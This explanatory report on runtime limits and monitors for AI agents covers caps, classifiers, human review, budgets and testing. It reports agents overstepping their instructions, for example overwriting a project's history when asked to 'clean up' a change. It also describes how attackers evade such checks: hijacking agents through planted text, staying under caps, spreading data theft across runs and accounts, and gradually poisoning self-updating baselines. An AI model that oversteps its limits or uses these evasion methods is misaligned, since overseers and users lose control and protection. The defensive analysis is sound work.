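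The two-stage classifier in Claude Code involves the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that adding the second stage cuts the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 alarm in 900 would be real with the first stage alone and 1 in 49 with both. The miss rates are based on only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

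### Broad rules and precise conditions

Monitors based on the type of action face the same trade-off. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general safety rules to recorded runs. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rules flagged about 70 percent of successful attacks but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs, as cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026).

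The recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack an agent. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs. The harmless sample is small, so the 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from 22 to 38 percent. The rules also flagged 71.8 percent of the attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks built from individually harmless steps.

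In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve actions later. The approval condition therefore always fails, and the rules flag every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, they flagged 97 percent of attacks and 79 percent of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 17 percent of attacks and 11 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking. Even review would be a heavy burden if attacks were rare, since with one attack in 10,000 daily runs, reviewers would face about 2,900 false alarms a day. The 29.3 percent false-alarm rate measures how often a rule fires, which may differ from the share of tasks that would fail if the rule blocked actions.

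Changing the rule for bank transfers to flag only payees who had never appeared in the user's account records cut false alarms from 44 to 24 percent, but also lowered detection from 79 to 70 percent. That test covered one model and only 25 harmless banking runs. Across 700 such runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and could not add any. An attacker can still defeat the check by planting a fake account entry, unless the monitor accepts only answers to lookups that the agent actually made.

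Zheng and colleagues found an even larger benefit from precision in a study of actions that become unsafe because a record changes after the agent has read it. One guard blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, another if the record's version number had changed, and a third only if a fact that made the action safe was no longer true. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes on a test database, the guards blocked 100, 80 and 0 percent of actions respectively. None let an unsafe action through under the conditions the researchers had written into the rules.

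The precise guard did worse outside those conditions. It missed all five additional hazards, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, while the two broader guards caught three of them. Replacing a broad limit with a precise condition therefore gives up some protection against hazards that nobody anticipated.

### Parallax and the last three attacks

Catching the last few harmful actions can mean blocking many legitimate ones. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested a security design, also called Parallax, that checks every action an agent proposes before the action runs. The test sent 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones directly to the checks, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. The default setting blocked 277 of the harmful actions and none of the legitimate ones. The strict setting blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 legitimate ones, or 36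 percent.

Moving to the strict setting caught another 1.1 percent of attacks and stopped another 36 percent of legitimate work. At a rate of one attack per 10,000 actions, the change would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 336,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Adjusting the threshold would not have prevented most of these false alarms, because 14 of the 18 came from a classifier that labelled ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. Fokou had trained it to recognise malicious text rather than harmful actions. The default setting instead sends such actions to a language model to judge. The other four false alarms came from that language model, which lacked the context to recognise the commands as harmless.

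The default results are probably too favourable. With zero false alarms in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Fokou also added rules to close gaps found during testing and then reported the improved results, so the final version was not tested on new cases.

### What human reviewers catch

Many designs leave the final decision to a person, which helps only if the person can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor and published the results in August 2026. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew that it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved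 the dangerous command, which never ran even if approved.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Some of the decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who approve quickly get there sooner.

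Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The setting was also artificial because the testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and developers working on their own projects might be more careful. The comparison counts only misses, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The study therefore can't show how often developers catch dangerous commands in real work, but it does show that experienced people can approve most of them when the commands appear among harmless prompts. The gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for moderate bias to explain.

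Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. This comparison also has weaknesses, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

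Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The two rates also aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance, because users often reject a plan to get a different approach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with one decision about a whole task than with repeated decisions about single commands. An operator can therefore ask reviewers to approve the plan, or a larger budget with the reason for it, instead of asking them every few calls.

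### Reviewers' attention as a budget

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the 100 false alarms a day in the earlier example take more than eight hours. An operator whose one part-time reviewer can check 30 alarms a day has to keep false alarms below 0.3 percent of runs. Cost estimates still matter, but they can't justify more alarms than the reviewer can check. Pramod and colleagues treat monitoring this way, fixing the share of harmless traffic that people can examine and then looking for the monitor that catches the most harm within that limit.

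Extra alarms also make each review worse. The expected-cost rule leaves this out if it treats β as fixed. Suppose reviewers catch 17 percent of the attacks among their first 50 alarms of the day and 5 percent after that, as the testers did. The tight cap raises 100 alarms a day, so reviewers catch an average of 11 percent of the attacks it flags. It flags 60 percent of attacks, so reviewers stop 6.6 percent of all attacks. The loose cap flags 40 percent of attacks but raises only about ten alarms a day, so reviewers catch 17 percent of the attacks it flags and stop 6.8 percent of all attacks. The tight cap would therefore give reviewers about ten times as much work without stopping more attacks.

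These rates come from quick approval prompts, and someone investigating a stopped run should do better. The calculation applies only if a reviewer can let the run continue. A cap that ends the run outright stops both the attack and the legitimate work, whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

### The case for tight limits and the case for loose ones

Supporters of tight limits point out that a stop usually causes little disruption and can be reversed, while harm may be serious and permanent. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of checks on agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, a miss means that the agent has acted outside its authorised scope, whereas a false alarm only sends a legitimate call to a person. The best evidence that stops cause little disruption comes from Claude Code, where a wrongly refused action usually leads to one retry.

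That evidence concerns refusals of single actions. Ending a run can destroy hours of work, and monitors such as the one in *Learn then Bet* sometimes end runs that needed no intervention. Pausing a run does little harm only if someone answers soon. Specifying whether a limit refuses an action, pauses the run or ends it resolves much of the disagreement over tight and loose limits.

The other argument for loose limits is that people switch off protections that interrupt them too often. Fokou compares over-strict agent security to the antivirus programs that people once disabled, but offers no data. Anthropic has data on permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving certain shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. A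 quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic classifier because fatigue was pushing its engineers toward such workarounds.

An operator can prevent users from removing a cap, but users may still move their work to a tool without one. If the tight cap in the example drove away a third of users, and attacks were spread evenly across all the original users, it would catch 40 percent of attacks overall, the same as the loose cap.

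### Graded responses

An operator can set more than one threshold. Responses that take little of reviewers' time and barely disrupt the run can start early, when most alarms are false, and the operator can save more demanding or disruptive ones for when the evidence is stronger. For example, an operator with a soft cap at 48 calls and a hard cap at 200 could also pause the run at 100 calls for a person to check.

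*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector of information leaks by agents and recommends a looser threshold for sending single calls to review and a stricter one for halting an agent. Because false alarms cluster in certain runs, the operator has to set the halting threshold using data from whole runs. The stricter threshold flagged only 0.1 percent of calls in runs where the agent refused to leak anything, but it caught only 26 percent of leaking runs by the time of the first leak, so halting alone would have been too late for the rest.

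Parallax orders its checks by the resources they use. Fixed rules resolved 15 percent of the 280 attacks in less than a millisecond each, classifiers resolved 58 percent, and a language model resolved 26 percent. Only one attack reached human approval, which the test simulated. Parallax also copies files before the agent deletes or overwrites them, so the user can restore them. This makes a miss less harmful and weakens the case for a tight limit, but only for actions that the software can undo.

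Agents are less likely to retry a refused action if they learn why it was refused. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded whether four small models retried them. The models retried after 48.2 percent of blocks when they learned only that the record's version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy. They retried after 1.6 percent when they learned which safety condition had failed and saw the current data. Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and saying that a condition had failed. Fewer retries mean fewer refusals counted toward escalation and fewer alarms for reviewers to read.

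Graded responses can't help when the harm comes before the response. In the replay of AgentDojo attacks, the rules fired before the final harmful call in 52 percent of cases, typically just one call ahead, and only at the harmful call itself in another 18 percent. In most of these cases, an alert that leaves the agent running would reach a person too late. For irreversible actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the first response has to be a refusal. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve one category of such actions, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

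## Attackers who use up a limit and attackers who stay under it

Attackers can defeat the purpose of a runtime limit in two opposite ways. In an exhaustion attack, they make an agent waste resources or reach its cap, so that legitimate work stops. In a normal-volume attack, they do harm with no more calls or messages than ordinary work needs, so they don't trigger the limit. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise lists resource abuse, or "Denial of Cash", as a separate goal from data theft and fraud. A limit that contains exhaustion may do nothing to stop theft, so an operator has to assess it against both kinds of attack.

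### How attackers exhaust an agent

An attacker can use up an agent's limits without access to the agent itself. *Persistent Billable State* and *Bounded Autonomy* study attacks in which the attacker controls material that the agent reads, such as tool results or error messages. The agent may then retry without making progress, or carry useless text from one model call to the next.

Retained text is expensive because the model processes it again at every later call. If the first request has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens and the agent makes N model calls, *Persistent Billable State* gives the total input as

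N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

If P is 2,000 and T is 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and twenty use 230,000. In the paper's tests, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 and the most expensive harmless one cost $0.025, although the harmless sessions had a different task.

A cap on calls limits the bill. But it helps an attacker who wants disruption, because every run that reaches the cap stops. A tight cap can stop legitimate work even when there is no attacker. One preset in *Persistent Billable State* allows five consecutive rounds of tool use, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth round. The researchers replaced it with a rule that also considers how fast the retained text is growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But the researchers had designed the rule using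 those same workflows, so this was not an independent test.

They also tried releasing money in stages. A run started with $0.10 and could receive up to $0.16 once separate software had confirmed its progress. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks this way, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The fixed limit cut off nine runs that had each reached nine of ten milestones. The larger budget alone might explain the difference.

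Attackers can overload human reviewers as well as use up budgets. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. An attacker who manipulated the sensor data could make the monitor send 96 percent of decisions to a person. Such an attack is easy to notice because the escalation rate rises far above normal, but the agent does almost no useful work while it lasts.

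### Bounded Autonomy: budgets that retries cannot renew

In *Bounded Autonomy*, trusted software called the Host divides each task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a one-time token budget. The agent may change its plan within a subtask, but retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't add tokens. The agent can start the next subtask only after the Host confirms the result in the business records, such as an order database, rather than relying on the agent's claim to have finished.

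The Host calculates the budget from harmless runs in four steps:

1. For each subtask in a complete, verified run, it works out how much token credit the subtask needed. Suppose two calls used 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, but the software had to reserve 12,000 for the second. The subtask needed 15,000 tokens of credit, although it used only 8,000.
2. It takes the most demanding subtask from each training task and finds the 95th percentile of these values.
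3. It adds an upper-tail correction. It splits the training tasks into five groups, calculates the percentile from four of them, and measures how far the tasks in the fifth lie above or below it. After doing this for every group, it picks the correction by the conformal rank rule with a 5 percent target.
4. It takes this total or the maximum cost of the subtask's first request, whichever is larger, and adds 2 percent.

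If the percentile is 20,000 tokens and the correction 4,000, the budget is 24,480.

With a 5 percent target, the rank rule needs at least 19 training tasks. The five domains in the study have 210, 60, 58, 23 and 3 training tasks. The paper's formula therefore gives no correction for the smallest domain, yet the paper reports results for it without explaining what replaced the correction. Unfinished training tasks cause a similar problem, because they count as needing an infinite budget. In the domain with 23 tasks, a single unfinished one would make the correction infinite. In the banking domain, the undefended agents completed 45 percent of test tasks. If they did as badly on the training tasks, the formula gives no finite budget there either.

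*Bounded Autonomy* acknowledges that the correction "does not provide a distribution-free finite-sample coverage guarantee", so the share of future harmless subtasks that fit their budgets could fall below 95 percent. One likely reason is that the final percentile uses all the training tasks, while each measurement behind the correction used a percentile from only four-fifths of them.

A gateway enforces the budgets by reserving tokens before it sends each request, much as *Agent libOS* does. The global cap always equals the sum of five amounts: tokens spent, tokens reserved for calls in progress, credit held by subtasks, unallocated credit and a recovery pool. Total consumption therefore can't exceed the cap as long as no call uses more than its reservation.

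The recovery pool lets an interrupted subtask resume. All subtasks share the pool, which holds 10 percent of the global cap and allows three attempts per run. Neither a successful recovery nor a restart refills the pool or resets the count. If every interruption brought new tokens, an attacker could get more by causing more interruptions.

### What the budgets saved, and what they cost

The study used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as airline and telecom customer service. It used 354 of the 569 tasks for training, 88 for choosing settings and 127 for the final test. The comparison agent divided its work into subtasks in the same way but had no budgets. On harmless tasks, the Qwen model succeeded 76 percent of the time with or without the defence, while DeepSeek succeeded 86 percent of the time with it and 83 percent without. Overall token use changed by less than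 2 percent for either model.

The researchers then ran three kinds of attack at four intensities each. These are the Qwen results at the highest intensity:

| Attack | Tokens per task without defence | With defence | Saving | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Useless text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% to 43% |
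| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% to 48% |

The defence worked best against oversized results. The attack raised consumption to five times the normal level of about 180,000 tokens without the defence, but by only about 17 percent with it.

Against persistent text, the 22.5 percent token saving is misleading because the defended agent also finished fewer tasks. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the defence and 495,000 with it. Against false errors, the defence reduces tokens per completed task from 508,000 to 432,000, so the 5.1 percent token saving understates its benefit.

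The drop from 57 to 43 percent is about 18 of the 127 test tasks. At the highest intensity of that attack, an attacker who wanted to stop work rather than run up a bill would have done better against the defended agent than the undefended one. At the three lower intensities, the defended agent did as well as the undefended one or slightly better.

Much of the defence's usefulness comes from the recovery pool. Averaged over all intensities, removing it cut task success from 58 to 21 percent for persistent text, from 64 to 23 percent for oversized results and from 55 to 31 percent for false errors. An operator who copies the budgets without the recovery pool would therefore make it much easier for attackers to stop agents from completing their tasks.

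All of these budgets apply to a single run and start afresh with the next one.

### What a cap guarantees against a normal-volume attack

When an attacker stays within the limits, a cap can still put a ceiling on the harm. The argument has four premises:

- Every harmful action requires a counted call, and no run can make more than C calls.
- No single call can do more than h in harm.
- Several calls together do no more harm than the sum of what each could do alone.
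- The attacker controls at most A accounts, each of which can start at most R runs.

It follows that

total harm ≤ A × R × C × h

With a cap of 48 calls and at most $3 of harm per call, one run can do up to $144 of harm. A hundred runs can do up to $14,400, and a hundred runs from each of ten accounts can do up to $144,000.

If the premises are true, the ceiling holds even against an attacker who knows the cap and plans around it. A detector that has to recognise attacks can't guarantee this. But each premise can be false, or true only with a number so large that the ceiling is useless.

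The counting premise fails if the counter leaves out some calls, such as those made by sub-agents. The premise about single calls is the weakest in practice, because many tools don't limit how much one call can do. A database query counts as one call whether it returns one record or a million.

Adding up the harm from individual calls underestimates the total when one call makes another dangerous. Reading a password may be harmless, and so is sending a routine message, but sending the password to a stranger is harmful. The STAC attacks mentioned earlier consist entirely of steps that are harmless alone. To keep the ceiling valid, the operator has to base h on the worst combination of calls, which may make h very large.

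A cap per run puts no limit on R or A, so each new run or account raises the ceiling.

### An email campaign, a bulk read and a payment

The argument gives very different results for three tasks, each capped at 48 calls per run. Suppose one email can have 100 recipients, one database query can return 10,000 of a company's 300,000 customer records, and one call to a payment tool can transfer the full $200,000 in an account.

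| Task | Worst case in one run | With the cap halved to 24 | A limit that fits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass email | 4,800 recipients | 2,400 recipients | Recipients per principal per day |
| Bulk data read | All 300,000 records | 240,000 records | Distinct records per principal per month |
| Irreversible payment | $200,000 | $200,000 | Approval, known payees and a maximum amount |

The cap limits mass email somewhat, but the number of recipients per message matters more. If the email tool accepts only one recipient per message, the worst case falls from 4,800 people to 48. A hundred runs could still reach 4,800, so the operator also needs a daily recipient limit for each principal.

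The bulk read needs only 30 calls, well below the cap. If the operator limits each query to 50 records, one run can read at most 2,400, and copying the whole database takes 125 runs. At ten runs a day, the copying takes about two weeks, and no single day's activity looks unusual. A limit of 30,000 distinct records per principal in 30 days would stop it on the second day, after a tenth of the records had been copied. But ten accounts with separate limits of 30,000 could still copy everything between them unless the operator counts their reads together.

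The payment takes one call, so a cap can't prevent it without blocking all payments. A maximum of $500 per payment helps, but a run could still make 48 payments and lose $24,000, so the operator also needs a limit on the total.

### How headroom enlarges the attacker's room

An attacker who takes over a run can use any calls the legitimate task doesn't need. A lookup that needs five calls leaves 43 under the pooled cap of 48. Without the 20 percent headroom, the cap would be 40 and the lookup would leave 35. With a separate cap of 6 for lookups, it would leave one. Most of the spare calls therefore come from giving lookups the same cap as research reports, not from the headroom.

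Headroom matters more for longer tasks. A report that needs 30 calls leaves 10 spare under a cap of 40 and 18 under a cap of 48, so eight calls of headroom nearly double what is left over. The hard cap of 200 suggested earlier, which hardly ever interrupts normal work, would leave 170. That cap is a good choice against faults when each call has a small, known cost, but a poor one when an attacker could use the spare calls to read customer records.

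A detector limits what attackers can do if they want to stay undetected, as *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) explains, and control engineers already judge detectors by how tight that limit is. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks (extended preprint)* (2018) measures security by the size of the set of states that undetected attacks can cause. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, describes similar worst-case limits for systems with CUSUM detectors. An agent operator can do the same by calculating, for each kind of run, the greatest harm possible while every counter stays below its limit. Unlike a detection rate, this figure doesn't depend on which attacks someone thought to test.

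It also shows why a limit can be useful even if attackers avoid triggering it. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) notes that a low threshold forces attackers to weaken their attacks to stay hidden, but also causes more false alarms. In the database example, smaller queries and the cap meant that the theft took 125 runs instead of one, which gives the operator many more chances to notice. Arunkumar and colleagues found that their monitor tightly limited what attackers who knew its thresholds could do in one step, but not over many steps.

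### Baselines that relearn themselves

Operators often update a limit from recent data, as AWS recommends, because normal work changes. But then anyone whose runs enter the data has some influence over the next limit.

Suppose an operator resets the cap every month to the 99th percentile plus 20 percent. If more than 1 percent of a month's runs end just below a cap of 48, the next cap is about 58. If runs keep ending just below each new cap, the cap reaches almost 100 after four updates, although no run ever exceeded the cap in force at the time. Attackers could cause this rise deliberately, and a broken tool could cause it by accident.

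Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured this effect in network security in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They studied a detector that relearned normal traffic every week. When trained on clean data, it missed about 4 percent of attacks. After an attacker had made traffic grow by 5 percent a week for three weeks, it missed about half.

How far a baseline can move depends on its memory and on how much of the data the attacker supplies. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that raises an alarm when a new observation is too far from the average of past ones. They measured the shift D of that average in multiples of the alarm distance. If the detector starts with n observations and the attacker adds i more, the largest possible shift is

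all past data kept: D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

fixed amount of data kept: D = i/n

With n at 1,000, moving the average by three alarm distances takes at least 19,000 observations if the detector keeps all its data, but only 3,000 if it keeps a fixed amount. The 3,000 figure is for a detector that discards average values to make room for new ones, and a detector that discards its oldest data is about as vulnerable. Keeping everything makes the baseline safer but slower to follow real changes in the work.

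Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, and the detector keeps accepting all the harmless data, the expected shift in the average never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times the alarm distance, however long the attack lasts. For a 5 percent share, that is about 5 percent of the alarm distance. But a 99th percentile can jump once the attacker's share exceeds 1 percent, as it did with the looping runs in a pilot. Limiting how many runs each principal contributes to the baseline therefore protects limits based on averages and limits based on percentiles, provided that the attacker can't open many accounts.

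Excluding runs that triggered an alarm isn't enough. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) reports that gradual changes could compromise a periodically retrained detector even under that rule. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), however, researchers tried to train a self-updating detector at a water treatment testbed to accept ten known attacks and succeeded with only four. Call counts are probably easier to shift than the testbed's sensor readings, which have to stay physically consistent with one another.

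The simplest protection is a fixed ceiling that no automatic update can raise. An operator can also compare each new limit with the original pilot, not just with last month's value, and require a person to approve increases. For thresholds that adjust to the current volume of data, *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) proposes monitoring the volume itself with a separate detector.

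Updating the baseline only after an inspection also helps, if inspections are frequent enough. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests on simulated engines, a persistent attacker could cause a false maintenance alarm in 64 percent of readings from healthy engines when the baseline was updated continuously. Inspections every 25 operating cycles cut this to 48 percent. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 66 percent, because the baseline was out of date and the monitor had to accept a wider range of values.

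### Secret and random thresholds

An operator should calculate the worst case as if attackers knew the caps and could stay under them, though there is no reason to advertise the caps to strangers. Kloft and Laskov reject relying on an attacker's ignorance, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a security mechanism should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Caps are especially hard to keep secret because users notice when one stops their run. Hiding a cap from the agent also prevents it from shortening its work to fit.

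Random thresholds are more promising because they can work even if the attacker knows the range and the probabilities. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) describes how uncertainty about the decision rule can push attackers toward less effective attacks. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, go further and conclude that a defender facing an adaptive attacker has to randomise. In their model, the attacker's payoff is

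reward of the attack − cost of detection, if detected

An attacker who is caught keeps the reward but loses opportunities for later attacks. The defender chooses at random among thresholds on the attacker's reward. The best mix of thresholds makes the chance of detection rise just fast enough to cancel the gain from a bigger attack. For example, if each extra stolen record is worth $1 and detection costs the attacker $20, each extra record should raise the chance of detection by five percentage points.

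In the model, random thresholds fail if a caught attacker can open a new account. The attacker then loses almost nothing by being caught, and the largest attack remains the most profitable at any mix of thresholds. Random thresholds therefore depend on linking an attacker's accounts, just as fixed ones do. They also don't stop the single payment, because one call is below every threshold in the range.

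Random hard caps would also be unfair to legitimate users. Suppose the software draws each run's cap at random from 40 to 56. A run that needs 48 calls is stopped whenever the cap is 47 or lower, which happens 47 percent of the time, even if the user is honest. The same task may fail on one run and succeed on the next, which makes failures hard to diagnose. Randomly choosing some runs for later review, including runs below every limit, avoids this problem. It also addresses the concern in *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* that attackers can adapt when investigations are too predictable.

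### Counting across runs and weighting by consequence

A limit on each principal caps the total across all of that principal's runs. The operator can combine several time windows, such as an hour for sudden bursts, a day for email and 30 days for slow copying of data. The longer the window, the harder it is to hide a large total by spreading it out. But legitimate totals vary more between principals than between runs, since a hospital and a one-person firm may use the same agent. A single monthly limit for both would either block the hospital's legitimate work or hardly constrain the firm, so the operator needs separate limits for customers of different sizes.

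Deciding which accounts to link also takes judgement. Accounts in the same organisation are easy to link, but separate accounts held by one attacker may have nothing obvious in common. Linking accounts on weak evidence, such as a shared office network, would make strangers share an allowance.

Attackers can also exhaust a shared allowance. If a support agent starts a run for every incoming email, outsiders could use up the whole company's daily limit. The operator can give runs triggered by outsiders a separate, smaller allowance, so that exhausting it doesn't stop the staff's work. *Bounded Autonomy* similarly uses a separate recovery pool within a single run, so that interrupted subtasks can't use the tokens meant for ordinary work.

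Weights deal with the large differences between calls. The operator gives each type of action i a weight w_i for its possible harm, counts the actions n_i, and requires that

sum of w_i × n_i ≤ B

over the chosen window. If every weight is at least as large as the worst harm the action can do, total harm can't exceed B, however many calls or runs the attacker uses. The premise about adding up the harm still has to hold, and all of the attacker's accounts have to share the same budget.

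For example, a principal might have 500 points a day. Reading a customer record would use one point, each outside recipient of an email would use two, and each small refund would use 50. That allows 500 records, 250 recipients, ten refunds or a mixture. Public searches could use zero points, so a long research task would not reduce the allowance.

Choosing weights requires estimates of harm, which a pilot of normal work can't supply. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that wrongly postponing maintenance can cost $50,000, while mistakes such as ordering the wrong part cost between $100 and $2,000, so they concentrated their checks on the decision about urgency. Even rough estimates are enough to rank actions that differ this much. The possible harm can also change over time. In simulations in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), changing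 the threshold over time reduced the defender's losses compared with keeping it fixed, especially when the possible damage varied. An agent operator could similarly lower the limit on outgoing messages once a run has opened confidential files.

Some actions would exceed the whole budget on their own. If the budget is meant to keep daily losses below a few hundred dollars, there is no point counting a $200,000 payment against it, and the payment needs separate permission. The agent can prepare the payment, while separate software restricts the payee and the amount, and a person approves the transfer. Such requests should be rare, so the approver has time to check each one and is less likely to develop the fatigue that routine prompts cause.

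## How to test a limit before and after it is enforced

A cap calculated from a pilot is a prediction about later runs. It can fail because the pilot was too small, because the work has changed, because the agent reacts to the cap, or because an attacker plans around it. Different tests detect these failures, and an operator would normally start them in this order:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
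|---|---|---|
| Held-out normal runs | Whether the cap fits runs that played no part in choosing it | Whether live work resembles the pilot |
| Replay of old traces | Which recorded runs each candidate cap would have stopped | What the agent would have done next |
| Log-only mode | How often the cap would stop current work | How agents and users react to a stop |
| Staged rollout | The effect of real stops on some of the users | Rare failures, until enough runs accumulate |
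| Attack tests | How much harm the tested attacks can do | How an untried attack would fare |
| Recalibration | Whether the cap still fits after a change | How long it will go on fitting |

### Held-out runs and the rule of three

Before calculating anything, the operator sets aside some of the pilot runs. The operator uses the rest to set the cap, then counts how many of the set-aside runs exceed it. All runs of the same task should stay in the same group, because a repeat of a task that helped to set the cap is not an independent check. If the operator adjusts the cap after seeing the result, the next check needs new runs.

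A clean result proves less than it seems to. If a cap stops a share p of normal runs, the chance that it stops none of n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, which for small p is close to

upper bound = 3 / n

If none of 100 held-out runs exceeds the cap, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3 percent, or 300 stops a day for an agent that makes 10,000 runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000. Each false alarm raises the requirement:

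| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | about 775 |

### Replaying old traces

In a replay, software applies a candidate cap to recorded traces and lists the runs that exceed it, so the operator can compare many caps without rerunning the agent. Cloudflare's *Find appropriate rate limit* describes a version for web traffic. The customer moves a slider over a chart of past request rates to see which clients a limit would affect, then does the same for a period with a known attack or traffic peak. A suitable limit blocks the outliers during the attack and lets regular traffic through.

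An agent's later actions depend on whether the software allowed its earlier ones, so replaying a recorded run under a new rule is valid only until the rule would first have acted differently. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows each recorded run to that point. If the run never reaches one, the recorded outcome stands. If the new rule would have ended the run, the operator knows everything up to the stop and only has to decide how bad an unfinished task is. If the new rule would have refused one call and let the agent continue, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

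Replay is therefore better for testing a hard cap that ends the run than for testing refusals and escalation counters. Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on agents working at a command line in a sandbox, and counted a run as harmful if the agent ran a command that broke a stated policy. For a rule that ended the run, replay predicted harm in 3.9 percent of runs, and harm occurred in 3.0 percent of live runs.

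They also tested two rules that refused risky calls and let the agent try again, using a log of 7,200 runs in which nothing had been refused:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs with at least one refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Runs with harm, as far as the log could show | 24–35% | 10–45% |
| Runs with harm, after rerunning the affected runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Runs with harm, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |

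The researchers decided in advance to approve a rule only if they could be 95 percent confident that harm was at most 25 percent and that enough tasks succeeded. They could not decide either case from the log alone. If they had treated each refusal as the end of the run, they would have approved the first rule, which failed the live test.

To fill the gap, Zhao and colleagues restored the sandbox to its state just before the refused call and let the agent continue from there. This gave the correct decision on both rules and used about half as many agent calls as the smallest live test that would reach the same decisions. An operator can do this only if the harness saved those states. The log also has to record when each harmful action happened. Without those times, the upper bound on the harm rate for a rule that ends the run rose from 6.4 to 15.9 percent, because nobody could tell whether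 the harm came before or after the stop.

### When a live cap met a working agent

*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a replayed tool-call cap with a live one. The agents act by writing blocks of Python, and one block can call many tools. The cap limited the calls in each block, not in the whole run. A "runtime contract" determines whether variables created in one block still exist in the next. The researchers trained agents to rely on surviving variables, then ran them both with and without variables carrying over between blocks.

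Researchers recorded the agents under a loose cap of 80 calls per block and counted the blocks that a cap of 25 would have cut short. For agents that lost their variables, the share was 53 percent on a task that involved inspecting items and choosing the most valuable set within a weight limit, 4 percent on a navigation task, and zero on a task that involved working out a hidden rule. The hidden-rule task allowed about 30 probes, more than the cap, but the agent spread them over blocks of at most 19 calls. An operator therefore can't tell from a task's total number of calls whether a per-block cap will interrupt it.

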